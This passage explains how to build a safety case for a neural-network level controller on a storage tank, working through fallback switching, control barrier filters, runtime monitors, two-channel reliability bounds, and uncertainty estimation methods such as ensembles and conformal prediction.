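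The tank's owner can work out the switching rule backwards from the trip point. Suppose the decision module checks the level every 10 seconds, and its fallback is to close the inlet valve. In the worst case, three things add up:

- The level rises for 10 seconds before the next check, at 2 millimetres a second, which adds 20 millimetres.
- While the valve closes steadily over 30 seconds, another 300 litres come in, which adds 30 millimetres.
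- The level sensor may read up to 20 millimetres low.

The total is 70 millimetres, so the module must switch at a reading of 3.93 metres. Once the level has fallen to, say, 3.5 metres, the old conventional controller can take over. The learned controller should stay off until someone finds out what went wrong, because otherwise it could repeatedly fill the tank to 3.93 metres.

Above all, engineers must prove that the fallback succeeds from every state in which it might receive control. In this example, the sum above proves this. For a system with more variables, such as an aircraft with pitch, speed and altitude, engineers often look for a Lyapunov function, a quantity rather like stored energy that keeps falling as long as the simple controller is in charge. If every state in which the quantity is below some value *c* is safe, the simple controller will keep the aircraft safe when it takes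 over in any of those states, so the module has to switch to it before the quantity reaches *c*.

The proof holds only if its figures are correct. If deposits on the valve lengthened its closing time from 30 seconds to 90, the level would rise by 90 millimetres during closing instead of 30, and the trip would have to act. A jammed valve would make the learned controller, the fallback and the old controller all ineffective, as would a level sensor stuck at 3.0 metres if the decision module used the same sensor. The fallback may also go unused for years, so operators have to run it regularly to find such faults.

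If these faults are rare, the switch makes it much easier for the learned controller to stay within 0.1 demands a year. If the controller would otherwise bring the level to the trip point once a year, the switch and fallback have to stop nine out of ten of those events. If it would do so ten times a year, they have to stop 99 out of 100. Engineers can also test the switch by feeding it bad valve commands, which is much quicker than waiting for the learned controller to produce them.

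Adelard expects that most AI systems will not have a conventional fallback, because anyone who could build one would probably use it instead. The tank is an exception because its old controller already works and the owner can leave it installed. But this also makes the learned controller harder to justify under ALARP, since the owner could keep using the old one.

The US Air Force uses similar switching logic on the F-16 fighter, but to supervise a human pilot rather than a learned component. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, in service since 2014, repeatedly predicts the path the aircraft would follow if it rolled upright and pulled up hard. It compares this path with a stored terrain map and takes control when the path would only just clear the ground. The designers made it act as late as possible because pilots who fly low on purpose would not tolerate constant interference.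 The Air Force credits the system with saving more than ten pilots, which is good evidence that late switching can work when the recovery manoeuvre is simple and well understood. Calculating a miss rate would also require counting the times the system should have acted and didn't.

### Correcting the command instead of replacing it

At each step, a safety filter passes on the learned controller's command if it satisfies a safety constraint, and otherwise substitutes the nearest command that does. One common constraint, called a control barrier function, limits how fast the system may approach a safety boundary, and the limit tightens as the system gets closer.

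For the tank, let the boundary be 3.9 metres, which leaves 100 millimetres below the trip point. The filter could allow the gap between the level and the boundary to shrink by at most 0.5 per cent of itself each second. With a floor area of 10 square metres, this becomes a limit on the inflow in litres per second:

permitted inflow = outflow + 50 × (3.9 − level in metres)

Suppose the outflow is 8 litres a second and the learned controller asks for an inflow of 14. At a level of 3.7 metres the limit is 18, so the filter passes the command unchanged. At 3.88 metres the limit is 9, so the filter reduces the command to 9. The gap between the level and 3.9 metres can shrink only by a fraction of itself, so it never closes as long as the formula describes the tank correctly and the valve can keep up.

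This design has no separate fallback controller, but the owner still needs an equivalent proof that in every permitted state at least one available command will keep the system within the boundary. The proof has to account for the valve's speed. If the outlet suddenly blocks, the permitted inflow drops at once by 8 litres a second, but the valve needs 12 seconds to reduce the flow by that much. In that time about 48 extra litres come in and raise the level by 5 millimetres, which is well within the 100-millimetre margin.

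Measurement errors are more dangerous. If the outflow meter reads 5 litres a second too high, the filter permits 5 litres a second too much. A learned controller that always requested the maximum would then raise the level to 4.0 metres, which is the trip point. Constraints can also conflict. If a car has a pedestrian ahead and a lorry close behind, there may be no command that keeps it a safe distance from both, so its designers have to decide in advance which constraint takes priority.

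The filter only has to cap a number when there is one valve, but with several actuators it has to solve an optimisation problem at every step, and the solver becomes safety-related software that needs its own verification. The Simplex switch is cruder, but its logic may fit on a page. The switch is probably the better choice for the tank, where the old controller is available and can take over for a day with little loss. A filter is more attractive on a vehicle, where an abrupt change of controller can itself cause a hazard.

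### What to monitor

Both designs depend on a monitor to detect problems. Adelard distinguishes environment monitors, which check the inputs and conditions, from health monitors, which check the AI's internal state, and behaviour monitors, which check the outputs.

On the tank, an environment monitor could check that the liquid's temperature, the supply pressure and the outflow are within the ranges the training data covered. Simple range checks are easy to verify, but they can miss unusual combinations of ordinary values, such as a high supply pressure with a low outflow. Detectors that look for inputs unlike the training data have to learn what is normal from those same data, and Adelard advises against relying heavily on them for now. For camera images, even the operating domain may be hard to check, since no simple formula determines whether the light is good enough. It may be easier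 to change the surroundings, for example by installing lamps and a light meter.

A health monitor might use the network's own confidence in its output. Such a monitor is almost always part of the AI component or dependent on that component's computations, so it shares many of the same weaknesses. Adelard advises against treating these confidence figures as probabilities or using them in reliability calculations. On the tank, a health monitor could give useful early warning, but the owner should not count it as a layer of protection.

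The case for independence is strongest for behaviour monitors, because a designer can write their rules without knowing how the network works. The 3.93-metre switching rule, for example, establishes only whether the tank can still be saved. Establishing whether the valve position is *correct* would require the missing specification. Adelard points out that tighter rules are easier to check but leave the AI less room to be useful. The normal range of operation should fit inside both the region where the system is safe and the region where the AI performs well, and the second region may have gaps that no test has found.

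In some applications, a conventional program can check an answer that it could not have found. For example, an AI may propose a sequence of robot movements, and a simulator can test it before the robot moves. Adelard accepts that even a high failure rate may be tolerable in such cases, because the system discards bad proposals and needs only one good one. A tank controller could use the same approach by simulating the next ten minutes before each valve movement, but the simulation would not include an unexpected blockage.

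### The operator as a fallback

When there is no conventional fallback, the system usually hands control to a person. Adelard distinguishes three roles for that person. A human in command has the AI act only on request, a human in the loop approves the key decisions, and a human on the loop supervises and can intervene. Adelard considers a human in the loop the most realistic arrangement for nuclear use, but unsuitable for rapid decisions. A level controller may move its valve every few seconds, so the tank's operator can only be on the loop.

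Time is then the main constraint. If an alarm sounds at 3.5 metres and the level is rising at 2 millimetres a second, the operator has about four minutes to notice, decide whether the reading is real, and shut a valve. Process engineers commonly assume that a trained operator fails to respond correctly to a clear alarm about one time in ten, but only when the operator has ample time, often ten minutes or more. In the worst case, the operator has less time than that. The alarm is also useless if it relies on the same faulty sensor as the controller.

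Even with enough time, the operator may not recognise the failure. An output can be wrong but plausible. Operators may trust a system too much because it has worked well on easy cases, or because its performance has slowly declined since they formed their opinion of it. They may also trust it too little and ignore a real alarm after many false ones. Adelard therefore wants operators to be able to do the task themselves, by hand or with conventional tools.

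That ability is hard to keep without practice. Bye asks whether people can still intervene after a long period of only monitoring, and whether a generation that has never done the work by hand will be able to judge it. Bye also suggests, as a "wild idea", mixing bad advice with good at random to keep operators alert. This might work for an advisory system but would hardly be acceptable in one that moves a valve. The tank's owner could have the operators run the old controller one day a month. This would maintain their skills and test the fallback, but it would not give them more than four minutes to respond. The safety case should claim little or no risk reduction from the operator in a fast rise, and perhaps a factor of ten in a slow one.

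### "The trip is unchanged, so safety is unchanged"

The remaining safeguard is the hard-wired trip. The owner has to show that it fails on no more than one demand in 1,000, acts in time even during the fastest possible rise, and shares nothing important with the controller.

Nobody has touched the trip, so its wiring and maintenance are the same as before, and the evidence for its hardware still stands. But the new controller can still make the tank less safe, because it can change both the demand rate and the pfd.

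A higher demand rate makes overfilling more frequent in the same proportion, as the tank's figures have already shown. The pfd can change because it is an average over the demands that actually occur. Suppose that 1 per cent of demands come with a sensor fault that also blinds the trip. The trip has its own switch, but a sticky deposit could foul both instruments, or a technician could calibrate both against the same faulty gauge. The trip then fails on all of those demands, and on one in 1,000 of the rest:

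effective pfd = 0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × 0.001 ≈ 0.011

The table shows what happens to the tank in each case.

| Demands a year | Share of demands that also blind the trip | Effective pfd | Overfills a year | One overfill in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | 0.001 | 0.0001 | 10,000 years |
| 1 | 0 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 1,000 years |
| 0.1 | 1% | 0.011 | 0.0011 | 910 years |
| 1 | 1% | 0.011 | 0.011 | 91 years |

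A shared fault in one demand out of a hundred raises the risk slightly more than a tenfold rise in demands does. To keep the effective pfd within 10 per cent of 0.001, the fault could be present in no more than about one demand in 10,000. Demands come once in ten years, so nobody can establish that by counting them. The owner has to establish it by inspecting the design, checking, for example, that the trip uses a float switch and the controller a radar sensor, and that different technicians calibrate them.

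Sensor faults often affect the old and new controllers alike, which leaves the comparison between them unchanged. But the old controller may have coped with a fault that the learned one does not. If the sensor reading froze, for instance, the old software might have raised an alarm and closed the valve, whereas the learned controller, with no frozen readings in its training data, might keep filling. A learned controller can also cause faster rises than the trip's designers expected. So the owner has to compare the kinds of demand as well as their number.

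With the trip's pfd held at 0.001, the tank's budget is at most 0.1 demands a year from all causes. These include errors by the learned controller that the switch misses, mistakes in the switch and the fallback, sensor and valve faults, and surges that no controller could handle. Some of these causes were already present and will use part of the budget, so the learned controller cannot have all of it. A demand with a shared fault counts as one demand in this budget but does about a thousand times as much harm as an ordinary one, so the owner has to deal with such faults separately.

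### Two channels, one of them simple

Multiplying the controller's demand rate by the trip's pfd is valid as long as the pfd is the right one for those demands. Multiplying the pfds of two protection channels is riskier, because it assumes that they fail independently. Suppose either of two programs can shut down a plant, and each fails on one demand in 1,000. If they failed independently, both would fail on one demand in a million. *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) recounts how experiments have repeatedly found that separately written programs do not fail independently. Some demands are harder than others, so if one program fails on a demand, the other is more likely to fail on it too.

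The effect can be large. Suppose 90 per cent of demands are easy and neither program ever fails on them, while each fails on 1 per cent of the hard ones. Each program then has a pfd of 0.001. Even if their failures on any given hard demand are independent, both fail on 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.01 of all demands, or one in 100,000. That is ten times the one in a million obtained by multiplying the two pfds. An assessor would have to know how difficulty varies across demands to calculate the right figure, and usually doesn't.

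Littlewood and Rushby avoid the problem when one channel is simple enough that it might contain no design faults at all. They call such a channel "possibly perfect", where perfect means that it would never fail in a way that matters for safety, however long it ran. Call the complex channel A and the simple one B. The argument has two steps:

1. The system fails only if both channels fail. B can fail only if it is imperfect, so the chance of system failure is no greater than the chance that A fails *and* B is imperfect.
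2. Whether B is imperfect is a fixed fact about its design and does not vary from demand to demand. If the two probabilities are known, learning that B has a fault somewhere does not change the chance that A fails on this particular demand. The two can therefore be multiplied.

This gives the bound:

system pfd ≤ (pfd of A) × (probability that B is imperfect)

The hard demands no longer matter, because the second factor is not a failure rate. The first step in effect assumes that an imperfect B fails every time A does. This assumption is very pessimistic, so it accounts for any dependence between their failures.

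The idea came from work on the Sizewell B nuclear power station in England. Its primary protection system has about 100,000 lines of code and was required to have a probability of failure on demand (pfd) no worse than 0.001. The secondary system is hard-wired and much simpler, and either system can shut down the reactor. If an assessor gave the secondary system a 5 per cent chance (an invented figure) of having a design fault, the bound on the pfd of the two systems together would be 0.001 × 0.05, or 0.00005. Random hardware failures would add to this.

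In practice nobody knows the two probabilities, and an assessor's doubts about them may be connected. If channel A fails a test because its developers misunderstood a requirement, the developers of B may have misunderstood it too. Littlewood and Rushby account for this by adding a probability *C* that something common to both channels makes them fail together, so the bound becomes approximately *C* + (pfd of A) × (probability that B is imperfect). They suggest 0.00001 as a cautious value for *C*, which brings the Sizewell illustration to 0.00006. The value of *C* comes from judgement, and in a very reliable system it can account for much of the total.

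The learned component has to be channel A, because nobody could seriously claim that a neural network is free of faults without a complete specification. Somebody might make that claim for a switch that compares one level with 3.93 metres. Littlewood and Rushby extend their analysis to aircraft designs in which a simple monitor watches a complex channel, and similar reasoning works for the tank. If the learned controller would bring the level to the trip point once a year, and there is a 10 per cent chance that the design of the switch and fallback has a fault, the expected rate is at most 0.1 demands a year, before adding sensor and valve failures.

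This average combines a 90 per cent chance of no such demands with a 10 per cent chance of up to one a year. In the second case, the tank would be well over budget for as long as the fault remained. An owner who wants to be 95 per cent sure of meeting the budget therefore needs either more confidence in the switch or a better learned controller.

Popov (2021), in *Conservative reliability assessment of a 2-channel software system*, found that an assessor who keeps the pessimistic assumption and then updates the result with test records can reach strange conclusions. Suppose A fails once in testing and B handles that demand correctly. Under the assumption, an imperfect B would have failed too, so the assessor must conclude that B is certainly perfect and that the system can never fail. In Popov's example, one such failure of A in 5,000 tests raises the probability that B is perfect from 50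 to 100 per cent. If B fails instead, that probability correctly drops to zero, but the calculated reliability of the system is then no better than that of A alone.

Popov also shows that recording only the whole system's results can hide a failure of B. If B fails while A works, the system still shuts the plant down, so the assessor would count a success and become *more* confident, even though the failure shows that B is not perfect. In *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*, Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues replace the requirement for a perfect channel with one for a "quasi-perfect" channel, which may fail extremely rarely. An assessor still has to record the results for each channel.

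The original bound still holds despite Popov's results, because it already assumes the worst case, in which an imperfect B always fails when A does. But if an assessor treats that assumption as fact when updating their belief about B, one successful catch raises their belief in B's perfection to 100 per cent. If, more realistically, an imperfect B would catch half of A's failures, one catch raises a 50 per cent belief only to 67 per cent. The tank's owner can therefore use the bound to set the budget for the switch, but should not conclude from a few successful operations that the switch has no faults.

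## Measuring how uncertain the model is about an output

The tank's switch acts at 3.93 metres regardless of how reliable the learned controller's latest output is. With an uncertainty estimate for each output, the system could be more careful when an output is less reliable. Suppose the learned controller contains a neural network that predicts the level 60 seconds ahead for any valve position, and the controller picks the position with the best prediction. A prediction of 3.50 metres might have a standard deviation of 25 millimetres in ordinary running, but over 100 millimetres in a cold start with a half-blocked outlet.

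When uncertainty is high, the controller can keep a wider safety margin, or a monitor can hand control to the fallback. Groß, Adler and colleagues (2022), in *Architectural patterns for handling runtime uncertainty of data-driven models in safety-critical perception*, simulated similar responses for vehicles driving in convoy. The distance a vehicle must keep depends on how hard the one in front can brake, which depends on the road's grip. A cautious designer assumes the best grip that could occur, which requires an average gap of 14.7 metres if the following vehicle reacts in 0.1 seconds.

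A learned estimate of the actual grip allows a shorter distance. The average distance fell to 12.6 metres when the system returned to the worst-case assumption for every estimate that was too uncertain, and to 10.6 metres when it instead added a margin just large enough to keep the chance of underestimating the grip within a fixed limit. The best version reduced the worst-case distance by 29 per cent, or by 13 per cent with a reaction time of 0.8 seconds.

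The simulation assumed normally distributed errors with a known spread, and limits as low as one in a million, so these figures show the benefit of a perfect uncertainty estimate. An overconfident estimate would put the vehicles too close together. The tank's owner could reduce this risk by setting a fixed minimum margin and using the estimate only to increase it.

An uncertainty estimate can also determine how much weight a piece of evidence gets. If two predictions of the level have independent errors with standard deviations of 20 and 40 millimetres, the usual way of combining them gives the more precise one four times the weight. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026) applies a related idea to test results. A cone detector found 2,334 of the 2,440 cones in its test. The method converts this result into a belief of 0.956 in the performance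 claim, a disbelief of 0.043 and an uncommitted remainder of 0.001. The remainder is tiny because the test was large, so the engineers enlarge it to allow for doubts about the quality of the data.

### Ensembles, Bayesian neural networks and Gaussian processes

To build a deep ensemble, engineers train several networks on the same task from different random starting weights, and sometimes on different versions of the data. Each network *m* outputs a predicted level μₘ and a variance σₘ² for the scatter it has learned to expect. The ensemble's prediction is the average of the μₘ, written μ̄, and its variance has two parts:

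total variance = average of σₘ² + average of (μₘ − μ̄)²

The average of σₘ² estimates the aleatory uncertainty, which comes from randomness in the plant. The average of (μₘ − μ̄)² measures how much the networks' predictions differ and estimates the epistemic uncertainty, which more data could reduce.

Suppose five networks each predict a standard deviation of 20 millimetres. In ordinary running, they predict 3.48, 3.49, 3.50, 3.51 and 3.52 metres. The aleatory part of the variance is 400 square millimetres and the epistemic part is 200, so the total standard deviation is about 24 millimetres. In the cold start, they predict 3.40, 3.48, 3.55, 3.62 and 3.70 metres. The aleatory part is still 400, but the epistemic part rises to 10,960 and the total standard deviation to 107 millimetres. The owner can therefore tell that data from more cold starts would help.

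However, networks trained on the same records can make the same mistake. If no record includes a blocked outlet, all five networks may predict a normal outflow and agree closely on the wrong level. Separately written programs can also make the same mistakes on hard demands.

A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution over its weights θ instead of one fixed set. Given training data *D*, its prediction averages over all plausible weights:

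p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, θ) p(θ | D) dθ

Nobody can calculate this integral exactly for a large network, so engineers approximate it. Of the common methods, Monte Carlo dropout takes the least computation. Dropout switches off a random selection of the network's units at each training step, and engineers normally disable it once training ends. In Monte Carlo dropout, they leave it on, run the network perhaps 50 times on the same input, and take the variance of the 50 outputs as the epistemic uncertainty. That variance depends partly on the fraction of units switched off, which engineers choose. *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (2025) uses Monte Carlo dropout to supply one input to a larger probability model of a system's safety.

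Rueß and Burton write in *Safe AI* (2022) that uncertainty estimates from Bayesian networks often match the observed errors better than those from ordinary networks, and that the estimated uncertainty rises for inputs outside the training data. But *A Study on Mitigating Hard Boundaries of Decision-Tree-based Uncertainty Estimates* (2022) points out that uncertainty estimates produced inside the model generally come with no statistical guarantee, and that they take a lot of computing.

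Gaussian processes suit smaller problems, such as learning how a plant departs from a simple physical model. For the tank, engineers already know that the level changes by (inflow − outflow) ÷ 10 millimetres a second, with flows in litres a second. A Gaussian process can learn the error that this formula leaves after 60 seconds. Its designer chooses a kernel *k*(x, x′), a function that gives the expected similarity of the errors under two sets of conditions x and x′. For new conditions x\*, the prediction has

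mean = k\*ᵀ (K + σ²I)⁻¹ y

variance = k(x\*, x\*) − k\*ᵀ (K + σ²I)⁻¹ k\*

Here y is the vector of errors observed in training, K is the matrix of kernel values between all pairs of training cases, k\* is the vector of kernel values between the new case and each training case, σ² is the noise variance, and I is the identity matrix.

Suppose there is one training case, the underlying error has a standard deviation of 30 millimetres before any data, and the noise has a standard deviation of 10 millimetres. Under the same conditions as the training case, the uncertainty about the underlying error falls to √(900 − 900²/1,000), or 9.5 millimetres. It rises back towards 30 millimetres as conditions become less similar.

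It cannot rise above 30, however, because the designer's initial assumption sets that limit. With the kernel and noise fixed, the variance depends only on *where* the training cases lie, not on the errors observed there, so surprising results do not increase it unless someone refits the kernel. The computation required by the standard method grows with the cube of the number of training cases, so ten times the data takes a thousand times the computation.

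### Conformal prediction

The methods above depend on assumptions about the model or the plant that may be wrong. Conformal prediction needs none about the model and only a weak one about the data, as the textbook *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains. It takes any trained predictor, measures its errors on cases kept out of training, and uses those errors to set an interval. *Conformalized Signal Temporal Logic Inference under Covariate Shift* (2026) states the rule for the common "split" version. With *n* calibration cases and a permitted miss rate α, the limit is the *k*th smallest error, where

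k = (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up

Suppose the tank's owner has 999 calibration cases and accepts a miss rate of 1 per cent. Then:

1. For each case, subtract the predicted level from the level actually reached 60 seconds later. A positive result means that the level rose higher than predicted, which is the dangerous direction.
2. Sort the 999 results from smallest to largest.
3. Take number 1,000 × 0.99 = 990. Suppose it is 35 millimetres.
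4. Add 35 millimetres to every future prediction to get an upper limit on the level.

Adding a new case to the 999 old ones makes 1,000. If all 1,000 are exchangeable, meaning that any order of them is equally likely, the new case's error is equally likely to have any rank from 1 (the smallest) to 1,000. It therefore has at least a 99 per cent chance of ranking in the first 990, which would make it no larger than the 990th smallest old error. This also holds for a poor predictor, but its interval will be wider.

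The method needs more cases to give a finite limit at a stricter level. At the 1 per cent level it needs at least 99, and with exactly 99 the limit is the largest error among them. A level of one in a million, like the strictest in the convoy simulation, would take at least 999,999 cases.

The 99 per cent is also an average over all the calibration sets the owner might have collected. About one in twenty sets of 999 gives an interval that misses more than roughly 1.6 per cent of the time. *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets* (2025) therefore proposes guaranteeing a minimum coverage at a stated confidence. For the tank, guaranteeing at least 99 per cent coverage with 95 per cent confidence means using the 995th smallest error instead of the 990th.

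### What a 99 per cent guarantee leaves out

If the controller makes one decision a second, it makes 86,400 a day, so a miss rate of 1 per cent allows about 864 misses a day. Most would be harmless, because the level is usually near 3.0 metres and an extra 40 millimetres does not matter, but the guarantee does not show which ones are harmless.

To keep the misses themselves within the tank's budget of 0.1 a year, the owner would need a miss rate of about 3 × 10⁻⁹, which takes some 315 million calibration cases. Collecting one case a second would take ten years, and successive seconds are too alike to count as separate cases. Misses also tend to come in runs. One bad hour could contain hundreds, and a run of errors in the same direction is what brings the level to the trip point. Groß and colleagues leave this dependence between time steps as an open problem.

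The average over inputs can hide a dangerous condition. If surges make up 0.5 per cent of operation, the interval could miss the true value during every surge and still meet the 1 per cent target. *CUBICS* (Herd, Kelly and Trapp, 2026) gives a real example from a network that detects people in road images. The network detected 65 per cent of people both overall and in clear daylight, but only 5 out of 22 in fog at dawn or dusk. The test set contained more than 24,000 people, so those 22 hardly changed the average.

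One remedy is to calibrate each condition separately, but the dangerous conditions are often rare. With 22 cases, the lowest miss rate conformal prediction can guarantee is 1 in 23, or about 4 per cent. To guarantee 1 per cent in fog, the engineers would need at least 99 cases of people in fog.

An uncertainty wrapper also groups inputs, usually with a decision tree that sorts them by conditions that affect quality, such as rain or poor light. It leaves the learned model unchanged. For each group, engineers count the errors on labelled cases and calculate an upper bound on the error rate at a chosen confidence. If the tank's predictor makes 3 bad errors in 600 cold starts, the observed rate is 0.5 per cent and the upper bound at 95 per cent confidence is 1.3 per cent. The wrapper attaches that upper bound to every cold-start prediction. A separate part of the wrapper estimates whether the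 input is within the intended scope.

Herd and colleagues tested the effect of sorting errors by moving results from clear days into the groups for snowy nights and foggy dawns. The estimates for both groups became too optimistic. The effect was stronger for foggy dawns, which had little data of their own.

Exchangeability also fails if the future differs from the calibration data. If only the mix of conditions changes, engineers can reweight the old cases, as *Conformal Prediction for Distribution-to-Distribution Regression* (2026) describes. Suppose cold starts were 2 per cent of the calibration cases but will be 10 per cent of future operation. Each cold start then gets a weight of 10/2, or 5, and every other case gets 90/98, or about 0.92. This works for two known categories, but *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) notes that such ratios are hard to estimate when inputs have many dimensions,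 as images do. Reweighting also assumes that the predictor's errors *within* each condition stay the same, but they would change if deposits slowed the valve.

The method in *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift* (Siahkali, Verma and Gupta, 2026) reduced the loss of coverage on shifted images without needing new labels, but it gave larger sets of possible answers.

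| Method | Cost | Main assumption | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | Several networks to train and run | The networks disagree where data are thin | None in general |
| Monte Carlo dropout | One network, but many runs per output | Random dropout imitates the range of plausible weights | None in general |
| Gaussian process | Grows with the cube of the training cases | The kernel and noise model suit the plant | Holds only if the assumed model is right |
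| Conformal prediction | A separate calibration set, then almost nothing | Future cases are exchangeable with calibration cases | Average coverage at the chosen level |
| Uncertainty wrapper | Labelled cases for every group of conditions | Future cases in a group resemble the counted ones | Upper bound on each group's error rate, at a stated confidence |

An owner can combine these methods by using an ensemble to estimate the standard deviation and conformal prediction to scale it. The interval then widens in a cold start and still has a coverage guarantee on average.

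### Checking the estimates against what happened

A predictor is well calibrated if events that it gives a 90 per cent chance happen about 90 per cent of the time. To measure this, engineers sort predictions into bins by stated probability. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between the mean stated probability in a bin and the observed frequency, weighted by the number of predictions in each bin. If a predictor gives each of a thousand situations a 99 per cent chance of being safe and 950 turn out safe, the ECE is 0.04.

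A low ECE does not make a predictor useful. Suppose 1 per cent of moments on the tank precede a dangerous rise. A program that always gives a 99 per cent chance of safety has an ECE of zero but never singles out a dangerous moment. The Brier score, which is the mean squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 or 0), exposes this better. *Timeseries-aware Uncertainty Wrappers for Uncertainty Quantification of Information-Fusion-Enhanced AI Models* (2023) splits it into three parts:

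Brier score = variance − resolution + unreliability

Variance depends only on how often the event occurs. Resolution measures how well the predictions separate risky cases from safe ones, and unreliability measures how poorly calibrated they are. The constant program has a variance of 0.0099, and its resolution and unreliability are both zero. A perfect predictor would have a resolution of 0.0099 and a Brier score of zero. The same paper separates the unreliability caused by overconfidence from the rest, which matters because only overconfidence makes the system less safe.

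Mao, Umasudhan and Ruchkin (2025), in *How Safe Will I Be Given What I Saw?*, tried to produce calibrated safety predictions for systems that steer by camera. They used a simulated racing car, a simulated cart balancing a pole, and a small physical car driving on a two-lane track. A network estimated from the last few images the chance that the system would be safe some number of frames later. For the racing car, safe meant being on the track, and the researchers collected 240,000 samples for training and 60,000 each for calibration, validation and testing.

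Recalibration made the predicted probabilities much more accurate in simulation. For a simple image network predicting 180 frames ahead on the racing car, the ECE fell from 0.139 to 0.009. The ECE remained higher on the physical car. It fell from 0.280 to 0.075 for the same type of network predicting 90 frames ahead, but only from 0.210 to 0.197 for one recurrent network predicting 60 frames ahead.

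The racing-car network also shows why expected calibration error (ECE) is not enough, because its probabilities could be right on average even if it missed many unsafe cases. When the researchers had this type of network predict only "safe" or "unsafe" 180 frames ahead, it labelled 54 per cent of the unsafe cases safe.

Mao and colleagues then used conformal prediction to bound the remaining calibration error in each bin, allowing the bounds to fail in up to 5 per cent of cases. The bounds averaged 9 percentage points for the racing car and held in 96.2 per cent of cases. They averaged 4 points for the cart and held in 96.1 per cent, and averaged 6 points for the physical car and held in 98.5 per cent. So when the stated chance of the racing car staying on the track is 95 per cent, the true average chance for that bin could be anywhere from 86 to 100 per cent. This range doesn't apply to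 any single prediction, and it is far too wide to support a claim about rare failures.

The same study tested how changes in images affected one of the system's networks, which judged whether a single image showed a safe state. On normal racing-car images, the network misclassified 0.42 per cent of unsafe states as safe. On forecast images generated by other networks, which had distortions absent from the training data, it misclassified 52.78 per cent. A method that adjusts the network's weights for each new image reduced this to 7.07 per cent, but it helped less for the cart, where the rate fell from 21.5 to 16.7 per cent.

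Those adjustments would be hard to justify in a safety case, because they keep changing the network in service. They work by making the network's predictions more confident and more consistent across altered copies of an image, which does not help if the predictions are wrong.

### Putting the estimate into a controller

Controllers that plan ahead can use uncertainty directly. In model predictive control, the controller repeatedly predicts the results of several possible sequences of actions, chooses the best sequence that meets its constraints, carries out the first action and plans again. Engineers can write one of the constraints as a probability. For the tank, such a chance constraint might be

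P(level in 60 seconds ≤ 3.9 metres) ≥ 0.99

If the prediction errors follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, this is the same as requiring the predicted level plus 2.33σ to be at most 3.9 metres. During ordinary operation, the ensemble's σ of 24 millimetres gives a margin of 57 millimetres, so the controller may plan for levels up to 3.84 metres. In the cold start, σ is 107 millimetres, so the controller may plan only up to 3.65 metres and has to close the valve sooner.

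The factor of 2.33 depends heavily on the errors being normally distributed. In a plant, stuck valves and sudden blockages often make extreme errors more common than a normal distribution predicts. If the owner knew only the mean and σ of the errors, a 99 per cent guarantee could require a margin of 9.95σ, or about 240 millimetres in ordinary running. Conformal prediction uses the measured 35 millimetres as the margin instead of assuming a particular distribution, which tightens the limit to 3.865 metres.

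A plan covers many moments, and a guarantee for each moment is weaker than a guarantee for the whole plan. With 60 one-second predictions, each with a 1 per cent chance of a miss, the chance of at least one miss could be as high as 60 per cent. Engineers can get a guarantee for the whole plan by recording the largest error in each calibration run and applying the conformal rule to those errors. Each run then counts as one case, so the owner needs 999 separate runs.

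Rahaman, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *When Environments Shift*, used this approach in a simulated two-lane corridor where a vehicle had to avoid two moving obstacles. They created ten test environments in which the obstacles' goals shifted further and further sideways. The target was 90 per cent coverage for whole runs. They compared four ways of setting the safety margin:

- a fixed margin from calibration data collected in one environment
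- a margin from synthetic errors, which a generative model produced to match the obstacles' observed sideways speed
- the synthetic margin plus an allowance for the generative model's own inaccuracy, estimated from test data
- the same, with the allowance calculated from a theoretical bound

When the vehicle planned once and then followed the plan, the fixed margin led to frequent safety violations, and synthetic errors alone led to some. Both versions with an allowance kept the vehicle almost perfectly safe and met the 90 per cent target in all ten environments, five of which were not in the generative model's training data. When the vehicle replanned at every step, it could correct its course, so collisions became rarer even where the intervals were wrong.

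These results support adding an allowance for change, but the test conditions were favourable. A single number that the vehicle could measure described the change in the environment, and the tests covered a known range of it. Rahaman and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can know the size of a shift without some prior knowledge. Their proof also assumes that the controller can find an acceptable plan at every step. Speed is another difficulty. Planning alone took about 42 milliseconds a step, and generating 500 to 1,000 synthetic errors brought the total to under half a second. The simulated vehicle moved in steps of 125 milliseconds, so a real controller would have to finish within that time to replan at every step.

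Changing the safety margin can also invalidate the calibration. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out that a new margin changes how the system behaves, and therefore the errors it will meet. On the tank, a wider margin would make the controller close the valve earlier and operate in conditions that were rare in the calibration data. The owner has to collect new runs with the new margin and check that the 35-millimetre figure still holds.

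### Whether a confidence value can count as a probability

Adelard advises keeping confidence values out of reliability calculations, whether developers train the network to output them, derive them from the strength of its output signal, or check how stable the output is when the input changes slightly. It calls any such measure of the model's internal state "at best an approximation". Relying on one is dangerous if, for example, the tank's level sensor freezes. The five networks then receive a steady, ordinary-looking input, so their estimates may agree but be far from the real level.

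Rueß and Burton propose using such estimates in a calculation. If every system failure starts with a fault in the learned component, then

P(failure) = P(failure | fault) × P(fault)

and an ensemble or Bayesian network could supply P(fault). Suppose the tank's networks put the chance of a badly wrong prediction at one in a million, and 1 per cent of such errors would bring the level to the trip point. At one prediction a second, that makes about 0.3 demands a year. If the true chance of a bad prediction were ten times higher, there would be 3 demands a year. The calculation does nothing to reduce an error in the confidence value, and checking a figure of one in a million would take about three million independent predictions without a bad one.

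Rueß and Burton describe parts of their white paper as sketchy and speculative. In a 2023 lecture, *Addressing Uncertainty in the Safety Assurance of Machine Learning*, Burton also warned that confidence scores do not necessarily indicate the probability that an output is correct. The proposal therefore needs a better source for P(fault) than a raw confidence score.

Supporters of uncertainty wrappers argue that wrappers can provide a guarantee. *A Study on Mitigating Hard Boundaries* accepts that estimates from inside the model lack guarantees, so a wrapper counts the model's errors from outside. Groß and colleagues define certainty as a lower bound on the probability that an output is correct, where the evidence justifies the bound at a stated confidence. They hope to connect such bounds to the numerical targets for safety functions.

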